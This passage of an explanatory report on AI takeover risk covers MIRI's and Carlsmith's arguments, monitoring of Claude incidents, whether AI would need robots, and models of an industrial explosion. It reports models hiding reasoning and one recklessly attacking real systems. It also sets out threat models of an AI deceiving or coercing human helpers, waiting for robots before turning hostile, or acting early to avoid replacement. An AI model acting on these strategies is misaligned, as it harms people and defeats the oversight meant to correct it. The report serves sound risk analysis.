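Hidden reasoning would be more worrying than anything in the four incidents, because it would remove one of the main ways to notice an AI planning something harmful. However, the sources are anonymous and the report gives no details of the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened or what the models were trying to do. An employee might also fear a model because criminals could use it for hacking, without expecting it to seek power. The report is good evidence that well-informed people are worried, but it gives little evidence about whether the models would try to take over. It also states that the models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually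 every field.

### Stopping it

MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people. In a week, each would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat a medieval one. MIRI accepts that inventions would not arrive 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time, but it expects good simulations and small, quick machines to shorten the wait.

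However, intelligence alone does not give power. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power depends on billions of people, their machines and centuries of accumulated knowledge. An AI would likewise need people or machines to keep its computers running.

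Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve one's goals, the most intelligent side wins by definition. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using the word only for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. His definition leaves open whether a more intelligent AI would win, which depends on what the AI has access to.

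Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of an AI without first giving it the right goals, for instance by monitoring it and restricting its access. They think this requires no scientific breakthrough and isn't even particularly hard. The Claude incidents give them some support. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, and its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. But the precaution failed repeatedly, and Anthropic didn't discover one January incident until August. MIRI would add that an AI buried underground with no connections would be safe but useless, and that companies build AI to use it.

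An AI might also benefit from keeping people around. Economists have long argued that a country can gain from trading with a less productive one, because each can concentrate on what it does comparatively well. MIRI replies that this holds only while trade is worth more than conquest or replacement. Humans stopped relying on horses for most transport after the invention of the car, for example. If an AI could use the land and energy that support a human worker to run something more productive, it would have no economic reason to keep the worker.

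Another hope is that AIs with different goals would keep one another in check. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* lists this possibility among common questions. Rival AIs could expose or block each other's plans, and companies already use some models to monitor others. But a balance of power does not protect groups too weak to be part of it. European empires kept one another in check in the late 19th century, for example, and still divided up most of Africa. AIs might treat humans the same way if they gained more by cooperating with each other than by protecting people.

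Similar AIs may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic tested a new monitor, itself based on a Claude model, that reviews records of a model's work instead of blocking actions live. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, though it would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Using many AIs as checks therefore helps most when they are different kinds and at least some reliably side with people.

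The outcome also depends on how much warning people get. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before a very large one, which would give governments and companies a chance to react. A reader commenting on *The Problem* on the LessWrong forum argues that MIRI's case relies heavily on very fast progress, and that the chance of a takeover would be much harder to judge if researchers had three years to study systems nearly as able as humans.

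The events of 2026 gave some warning, and companies responded with new monitors and tests, but they do not yet look well prepared. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, although the index grades company practices and not the safety of individual models.

### Making the loss permanent

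The main reason to expect an AI takeover to be permanent is that an AI able to win control could use the same abilities to keep it. It would also have the advantages that would help an AI-enforced dictatorship last, such as exact backups.

MIRI expects humans to die out. A superintelligence might use up the land, water and energy that people live on. It might kill people because they could build a rival AI. Or it might destroy them by accident, if fast-multiplying machines gave off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable. It could do any of these without bearing people any malice.

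Humans could still have a worthwhile future if the AI treated them well, or if it lost power while enough people were still alive. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, if people choose it knowingly. But a takeover by definition removes that choice, and an AI with the wrong goals would treat people well only by luck. Permanence seems to be among the easiest of the six premises to accept, once the others are granted.

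### Carlsmith's numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in his own version of the argument, assuming the earlier steps had come true. His steps do not exactly match the premises above. "Dangerous" systems in the table are ones that would seek power in ways their makers did not intend.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful, planning AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
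| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points for takeovers that did not fit all six. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate steps.

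The first two steps are now much more likely, because companies already sell AI agents that make and carry out plans, and their models rival experts in some kinds of research. If both steps were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the total would be about 9.9%. Those four figures might need to rise too. When Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, he was allowing for up to 50 years of progress on the problem, and researchers may have far less time.

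The total depends heavily on the two steps he rated at 40%. If we treat the first two steps as certain, lowering both 40% ratings to 20% gives a total of about 2.5%, and raising both to 60% gives about 22%. No experiment so far can show which figure is closest to the truth.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the total too low. People dislike giving any step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower total. They may also fail to imagine fully what the world would be like if the earlier steps had come true. On the other hand, he suspects that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong and that having so many friends who worry about AI affects his judgement, both of which could make his estimate too high.

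MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon. Multiplying the probabilities of six steps gives 90% only if they average about 98%. MIRI would answer that the steps are not independent, because one very capable AI with the wrong goals would make most of them true at once. That is reasonable for the last few steps, but harder to accept for whether the AI would have the wrong goals in the first place. The newest Claude models have improved in this respect, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement will last as models become more capable.

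## Whether a superintelligence would need robots

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because people operate and repair the electric grid that powers its chips. The research group AI Impacts points out that the grid has many parts that can break, and that somebody has to make the replacements. People also do many of the steps in making new chips.

The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover rests on the claim that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. If so, it also has a reason to keep power-station engineers alive until something else can do their work. For example, an AI trying to prove as many theorems as possible would prove far fewer if its data centres lost power a month after it took over.

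*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) expresses this as a mathematical model. AI systems copy themselves generation after generation, and occasional shocks wipe them out unless something restores them. Let p be the chance of a shock in each AI generation, and M the number of AI generations that fit into one human generation. If no people are left and the AIs cannot restore themselves, the chance that they die out within one human generation is at least

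1 − (1 − p)^M

With a 2% chance of a shock and 100 AI generations, for example, it is at least 87%. This result no longer holds once the AIs can restore themselves well enough to keep growing, because their numbers can then rise without limit whatever happens to people. In the model, this protection comes entirely from the AIs' dependence on people, so it ends when they stop being dependent. The model doesn't show how fragile real AI systems are.

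### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the point at which AI would no longer depend on humans. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines matter as much as the intelligence, so an AI clever enough to run every power station is not self-sufficient if people still run them all and there are no robots to take over.

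Such a population would have to do at least five jobs:

- **Power:** keep the existing power stations running and build new ones.
- **Repair:** maintain and eventually replace everything that wears out, including the buildings that house the chips.
- **Mining:** dig up raw materials, such as the very pure quartz used for silicon.
- **Chipmaking:** turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto them with some of the most complicated machines in the world.
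- **Robot-making:** build the robots that do the other four jobs.

At first the AIs could also multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. But Cotra expects those gains to run out. Over longer periods the AIs would need new sources of energy and materials, and would have to cope with pollution from their own industry and solar storms that can damage power grids.

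Each job depends on the others, so failure at one eventually stops them all. Suppose 20% of the robots wear out every year and the factories can replace only 15%. The robot population then shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. An AI in this position could outlast humanity by decades without being self-sufficient.

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities. She also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody can tell whether the AIs could manage without people.

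### When people no longer add anything

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any industry. Each depends on how much the industry would produce if all the people in it stopped working.

| Threshold | Output without any people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Falls, perhaps drastically, but not to zero |
| Parity | Falls by less than it would if the industry lost its AIs instead |
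| Supremacy | Rises |

Farming has not reached even the lowest threshold. Without tractors and other machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because no one would operate the machines. Chess has reached the highest threshold, since a human who teams up with a top chess program can only slow it down or make it play worse.

Cotra's most distant milestone is supremacy in AI production, meaning the whole chain of mines, power stations and factories that makes and runs AI systems. Running that chain takes such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that she thinks AI would then beat people at practically any physical goal with a measurable result, from launching a rocket to mining ore. She expects every country to rely on a fully automated army by that stage, so AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried. Governments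 might still keep human soldiers, but their armies would then be weaker than their rivals'.

AI could endanger humanity's survival long before this, because an AI economy could outlast people without producing more than they do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Cotra's median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032. Its own median is late 2034, for a harder version of the milestone that also includes fighting wars.

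### Ten years or fifty

Others think these dates are far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January she had thought it possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics in his newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

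Lee relies mainly on how slowly robots have spread in the past. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots bring people lunch at a university. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software could already handle about 99% of cases, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Now that the cars work, Waymo still needs years to build more of them and get permission to run them. Lee expects a similar delay of 10 to 20 years between the first robot that can do whatever a person can and the hundred million or more cheap, durable ones needed to replace people.

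Cotra and Lee agree that present humanoids are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is the software, in which case existing robots could become useful as soon as they got a better model. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

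Figure's home trials partly support Cotra's view, since adding training data greatly raised the robots' success rate, but they show little about how long the motors will last.

Factories also depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes.

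Lee is not sure the profits would be so large. Chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, so replacing the remaining staff might save on salaries without increasing chip production much. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that a shortage of trained workers holds back plans to build factories in the United States. Lee agrees that companies will push to automate tasks that limit chip production.

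That incentive is weaker for the thousands of obscure parts and materials that chip factories buy from other industries. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at around the same time from one broad kind of training. Lee expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialised machines with people. A robot bolted to the floor can do 95% to 99% of a job if somebody brings it a box of parts, and a company may never find it worthwhile to automate the rest.

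These remaining tasks could require many people because they are scattered around the world. Suppose an AI economy has 100,000 mines, substations and factories, and each needs four people to cover its shifts. It would need 400,000 people even if robots did nearly all the work. Lee thinks an AI might be able to run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. But Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, rather than the thousand Cotra suggested. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people.

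Much of the disagreement is about how far greater intelligence can speed up physical work. Lee's examples come from human engineers working at human speed, while Cotra expects AI to become far better at picking up new skills. The mathematical results of 2026 support her view for intellectual work. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing whether a motor lasts a year can take a year unless engineers have a reliable shortcut. Her date therefore looks plausible for acquiring the knowledge an AI would need, but optimistic for developing the machines.

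### Routes without robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct people and laboratory machines to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves, as bacteria do. These might eventually replace mines, factories and even chips. She finds it hard to justify giving this route a very low probability.

Lee does not rule it out, but he compares it with building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Copying the abilities of living things might also require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Nobody has built such devices, so this route depends almost entirely on how much a superintelligence could discover that people have not. If it worked, tracking the number of humanoid robots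 in the world would not help people see the danger coming.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch in robotics over the next two or three years. Cotra would watch how quickly robotic hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. She would push her dates back if general-purpose robot software stagnated. Lee would also watch price and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

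Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised robots. Cotra sees any machine that takes over human tasks in the AI supply chain as a step towards self-sufficiency. She wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how many people it still needs. Lee thinks rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people remain essential.

The number of humanoid robots rose quickly in 2026, though Epoch AI cautions that it rose from a tiny base. Lee's test is whether robots are cheap and reliable, so the rise in numbers does not yet meet it.

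### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Dependence on people would also make it harder for an AI to finish an attack on humanity. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and ignored any disaster that left survivors.

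The team studied three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

| Danger | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction, because people are too numerous and scattered |
| Engineered pandemics | Not shown to be a likely cause of extinction, but impossible to rule out |
| Ordinary global warming | Not an extinction threat, even if AI accelerated it |
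| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat in principle, though it is unclear what AI would contribute |

In a pandemic, the main obstacle to extinction would be isolated communities. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team also warned that several disasters together could cause extinction even if one alone could not, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

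The team concluded that in all these scenarios an AI would have to aim at human extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep working without human maintainers. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI didn't meet all four requirements, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build one that does, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

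The last requirement would matter even to an AI with no goal of surviving. If it started a disaster that killed most people, it would have to take further action to reach the survivors in remote or isolated places. By then, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The AI would probably stop working before it had killed everyone.

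RAND's conclusions are good evidence that killing everyone is much harder than causing a global catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might find methods that three researchers did not think of. The study also assumes that an AI must aim at extinction, whereas MIRI expects people to die as a side effect of fast-growing machine industry. However, that industry would have to be self-sufficient, so MIRI's scenario still requires machines that can replace human workers.

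### Ruling through people

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI that still needed workers could try to control them instead of killing them. He sets aside why AIs would want to defeat humanity and asks what would happen if a great many of them tried together. He assumes they have no bodies and are no more intelligent than people. Using an older report by Cotra, he estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

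Karnofsky compares AIs without robot bodies to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They could earn money and pay people who didn't know whom they were working for. They could also deceive or threaten people, or truthfully promise to treat their helpers well after taking power. Because the helpers would legally own any land and computers, the authorities might not notice the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that if robotics lagged behind, a rogue AI could still gain power by influencing political leaders and paying individuals or companies to carry out tasks.

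Human helpers are also a weakness, since they can change their minds, talk to the police or do the job badly. Karnofsky admits that the AIs would have a harder time because people could unplug the servers. His scenario also needs huge numbers of AIs to cooperate against people without anyone stopping them in time, and researchers have not seen anything like that yet.

If an AI needed tens of millions of human workers, it would be hard to deceive or coerce them without anyone else noticing, and they could shut the AI down by stopping work together. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, willing defectors or frightened captives might be enough. An AI takeover could therefore become much easier well before AI was fully self-sufficient.

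### Waiting for the robots

An AI might also behave well and let its influence grow, turning hostile only after people had built the machines it needed. It would not have to persuade anyone to build them, because companies are already trying to automate their factories for profit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people would help make the first advanced general-purpose robots while AIs designed them and managed the work.

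Its dependence would probably shrink in stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how this might happen if AI-run industry spread into space. Early outposts would still get precision parts and specialised tools from Earth, while later ones would make more of their own. According to the paper, the whole project would take several decades to a century, even with much better robots, and the machines would benefit from cooperating with people for most of that time.

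*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a story in which two AGI systems rely on human helpers and wait until they no longer need them. The systems declare themselves the new government, and a large minority of people accept them. After a world war between supporters and opponents, the survivors live pleasant lives under AI rule but no longer have the power to investigate matters of security. The AIs kill everyone only after quietly building a robot economy that doesn't need humans. The story is not evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows that humanity could lose control long before it died out.

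Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because developers might discover its goals or replace it with a newer model that had different ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an AI that expected to be replaced might act early, even if it was not certain to win. An early attempt would be more likely to fail because the AI would still depend on people, and a failure might give them a valuable warning.

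### AI that doesn't care about surviving

Dependence on people is a weaker constraint on an AI that has no reason to preserve itself. Such an AI might have a goal it could achieve once and for all, or a human might have ordered it to cause as much destruction as possible. An AI might also misjudge how much it depends on people. Claude Mythos 5's reckless attack on real computer systems shows that a capable AI does not always weigh the consequences carefully.

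According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself, or rule over living people. To rule a world without people, it would need machines to run it. Even the self-destructive AI would face the problem RAND identified, since its power might fail while some people were still alive. It could more easily cause a collapse than extinction, and the survivors would probably recover if nothing was left to stop them.

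### Why disempowerment needs fewer robots

An AI's dependence on human workers would protect humanity from extinction much better than it would protect individuals. If Cotra is right that AI needs tens of millions of workers, that is roughly 1% of the world's population or less. Even if it needed ten times as many, it could survive without most of the people alive today. It would have a reason to keep enough people to run its machines, but no reason to treat them well or give them a say.

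An AI's need for human workers would not guarantee people any power. Slave owners depended on the work of enslaved people, in some societies for centuries, and still denied them any say in how they lived. An AI that watched its workers closely and controlled their food and money might hold power in a similar way. Its rule would be less secure than one backed by robots, because millions of workers might one day refuse to cooperate. The AI's need for people therefore makes permanent disempowerment less likely, but it lowers the risk of extinction more. The AI could remove the danger of a strike if it used its power to have robots built.

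People are also becoming dependent on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still find it almost impossible to do so. If a hospital or a bank has no other way of working, disconnecting its AI could cause immediate harm. People could then lose control in practice while AI still needed them to repair its power stations. Independent backup systems and staff who had practised working without the AI would make it easier to switch off.

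## How fast robots could multiply

An industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration in the growth of physical production once robots can build more robots and factories. If one happened, an AI might need human workers for only a few more years, and people would have little time to respond to the danger. The speed of the explosion depends mainly on how long a fully automated industry would take to copy itself.

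### From human hands to automated factories

Production could speed up before robots are good enough to replace people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch their work and advise them on what to do next. They estimate a twofold gain from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, a threefold gain from better management, and another twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

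That is probably too optimistic. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers similar evidence in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A factory that outperforms 90% of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. Binder thinks AI could remove only about a third of such differences, because the rest come from factors such as location, pricing and errors in the data. On his figures, better management would bring much less than a threefold gain.

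People can only work so fast, so growth beyond this point would need machines that do all the physical work, including making more machines. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could then double in about a year, though one passage of their appendix suggests a few years. They base this partly on American manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that added value went into new factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Round-the-clock work and better management might cut this to one year. They call their paper a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

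Much later, the machines might become very small, since small things are generally quicker to build. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but robots, unlike animals, would also have to build steel mills and power stations.

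Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in AI software to take off first. They think intellectual work is easier to automate, partly because there is far more data to learn from. They also expect software to improve faster, since AI programs double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years. Once developers have trained a model, they can run millions of copies, but even with a perfect robot design, manufacturers would need years to build a million robots.

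The machines would reproduce as a group, by making parts for one another, rather than each copying itself. Most of them need not be humanoid. Humanoids would be useful at first, in workplaces built for people, but a self-driving lorry is a better way to automate deliveries than an ordinary lorry with a robot driver. Factories built for machines could also fix tools directly to robotic arms, which would then not need hands.

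### Binder's calculation

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work using present production methods. The main calculation starts with the US government's 2017 input-output tables for 398 sectors, which record what each sector buys from the others. Steelmakers, for example, buy iron ore, coal and electricity. Binder then adds estimates of the buildings and machines each sector needs and how quickly they wear out.

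He then replaces the workers with computing power and, for physical jobs, robot bodies, which he assumes cost $30,000 each. A robot working around the clock for a year in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

Lastly, Binder assumes that people consume nothing and that all output goes into production. In an economy with only one industry, the growth rate would be

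g = (1 − a − d) / b

For each dollar of yearly output, a is the value of the materials and energy used up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment needed. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the growth rate g is 0.8 a year. New machines start making more machines straight away, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, or about ten months in this example.

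With 398 sectors, a, d and b become tables of numbers, called A, D and B, because machine makers need steel and steelmakers need machines. The equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every sector's output. Production uses up part of it (Ax), part (Dx) replaces worn-out equipment and the rest (gBx) expands the economy. Binder uses a method that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. If factories run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance, that rate is about 0.79 a year, so the economy doubles in under 11 months.

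Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would make little sense anyway without robots to staff them, because no people would be available to do it.

Binder also tests less favourable assumptions.

| Assumptions | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
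|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Basic case, but mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| As above, with construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| As above, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The delays are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders use their materials gradually over about a year of construction, so the average wait is six months. The consumption figure is the least certain because it depends on how much people would give up now to have more later. The last three rows also keep the robot price at $30,000, so more expensive robots would lengthen those doubling times further.

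Growth could also be faster than in the basic case. An economy without human workers would not need offices or driver's cabs, and could use cheap machines that wore out quickly. Old methods might become worthwhile again if robot labour were nearly free. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Binder estimates that changes like these could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though he admits several are very uncertain.

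The economy would not grow at these rates immediately. Machinery would first have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, its share in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction from 5% to 20%. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

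But a large national effort might not be necessary. In a simpler model, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of American GDP into a separate automated economy, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP a year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve, because the automated economy soon grows mostly from its own reinvestment.

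### From 54,000 humanoids to a billion

Counterpoint Research's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 humanoid robots, not counting older ones. That number would have to double about 14 times to reach a billion, or roughly one robot for every eight people (54,000 × 2^14 is about 885 million).

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|
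| 6 years | Industrial robots, as cited by Davidson and Hadshar | 85 years |
| 1 year | Estimates for a fully automated economy | 14 years |
| 6 months | Recent growth in humanoid shipments | 7 years |

None of these is a forecast. The six-year figure describes conventional industrial robots, so robots that can do almost any job could multiply far faster. The figure is also slightly out of date. The International Federation of Robotics reports that the number of industrial robots in use rose 9% in 2025, to 5 million (IFR, 2026). At that rate, the number doubles every eight years, and 14 doublings would take more than a century.

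The estimate of yearly doubling assumes that machines already do all the work. People still build today's humanoids, so the 14 years of doubling cannot start yet. The estimate also covers a whole economy of machines, and relatively few of them might be humanoids.

The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026) reports that shipments grew nearly fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The seven-year figure comes from applying that growth rate to all the humanoids in the world. But growing that fast is much easier from a tiny base. If the total quadrupled every year until it reached a billion, factories would have to make about 750 million humanoids in the final year alone.

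Professional forecasters expect much slower growth. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will grow by nearly 95% a year, to just over 510,000 robots in 2030. Adding up the yearly shipments gives roughly a million robots by the end of 2030.

Doubling times could also shorten as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The robots would reach a billion in under six years, with the last doublings taking about three weeks each. But even a fast Chinese project needs at least six months to build a factory, so doubling times would have to stop halving like this before then, unless engineers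 found a completely different way of making robots.

### Gears, chips and raw materials

The parts now in shortest supply are reducers, precision gears that convert a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any. Humanoids with more dexterous hands might each need three times as many reducers.

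Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so Epoch AI expects their makers to expand production. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Epoch thinks the world could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. These estimates assume that people run the factories, so robots that can build factories could speed up production later. But at a steady 10 million a year, making a billion humanoids would take a century.

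Chip factories may be a worse bottleneck. Data centres make up only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so even very expensive chips would not slow it much. When he gave each industry its own delay, including the time needed to get a new chip factory working properly, the growth rate stayed close to 0.7 a year. That version assumes AI removes all regulatory delays and every project matches the fastest ones on record. It shows that chips need not take up much of the economy, but even a small industry can hold up everything else if only a few companies know how to make its machines.

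Most metals should not be a serious problem. Copper is among the scarcest important metals, because miners have already extracted much of the best ore. Binder estimates that a fivefold expansion of the economy would double the equipment needed to mine each ton. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is plentiful.

Oil is much scarcer. About 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain, and Binder thinks building an economy five times as large would take 2.5–3.5 trillion. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.45 a year, and switching to nuclear power would cut it to about 0.50. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so an economy running only on solar power would grow more slowly still.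 Energy therefore looks more likely than metals to slow an industrial explosion, but a doubling time of two years would still be very fast.

### Demand and regulation

People might not want so many goods. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, and further growth would need another motive, such as an arms race, competition between companies or the goals of an AI.

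An arms race could lead countries to reinvest what they produce instead of consuming it. Suppose two countries start out equal and can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvest everything. If one does so while the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the other's production after two years. Each country would therefore have a reason to put off consumption for as long as its rival did.

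Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and any place that allowed the robots would soon overtake places that banned them. This argument is more convincing for the long run than for the first few years. Only a few countries can make advanced chips, and nearly all humanoids come from China, so a handful of governments could delay an industrial explosion elsewhere if they agreed to restrict exports.

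### Why economists expect less

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Their forecasts differ from Binder's partly because they make different assumptions. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, and objects that the estimate in effect froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level. Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP. If machines made cars almost free, the number of cars could soar while their total value barely rose.

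A deeper disagreement is about tasks that machines cannot do. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links", because they hold back production however good machines become at everything else. They calculate that most of the productivity growth in American businesses from 1950 to 2023 came from using machines for more tasks. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of that growth would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines.

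Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. They could carry boxes, but they couldn't adjust a chip-making machine if only a few thousand people know how. Twentyfold growth is also only a little over four doublings, so for growth to continue, the last tasks would have to be automated by then, as Binder expects.

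People who expect AI to advance very fast can still doubt that it will cause explosive economic growth. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critic expects AI to hugely accelerate science but forecasts economic growth orders of magnitude below the explosive estimates.

### Robots that can do the work

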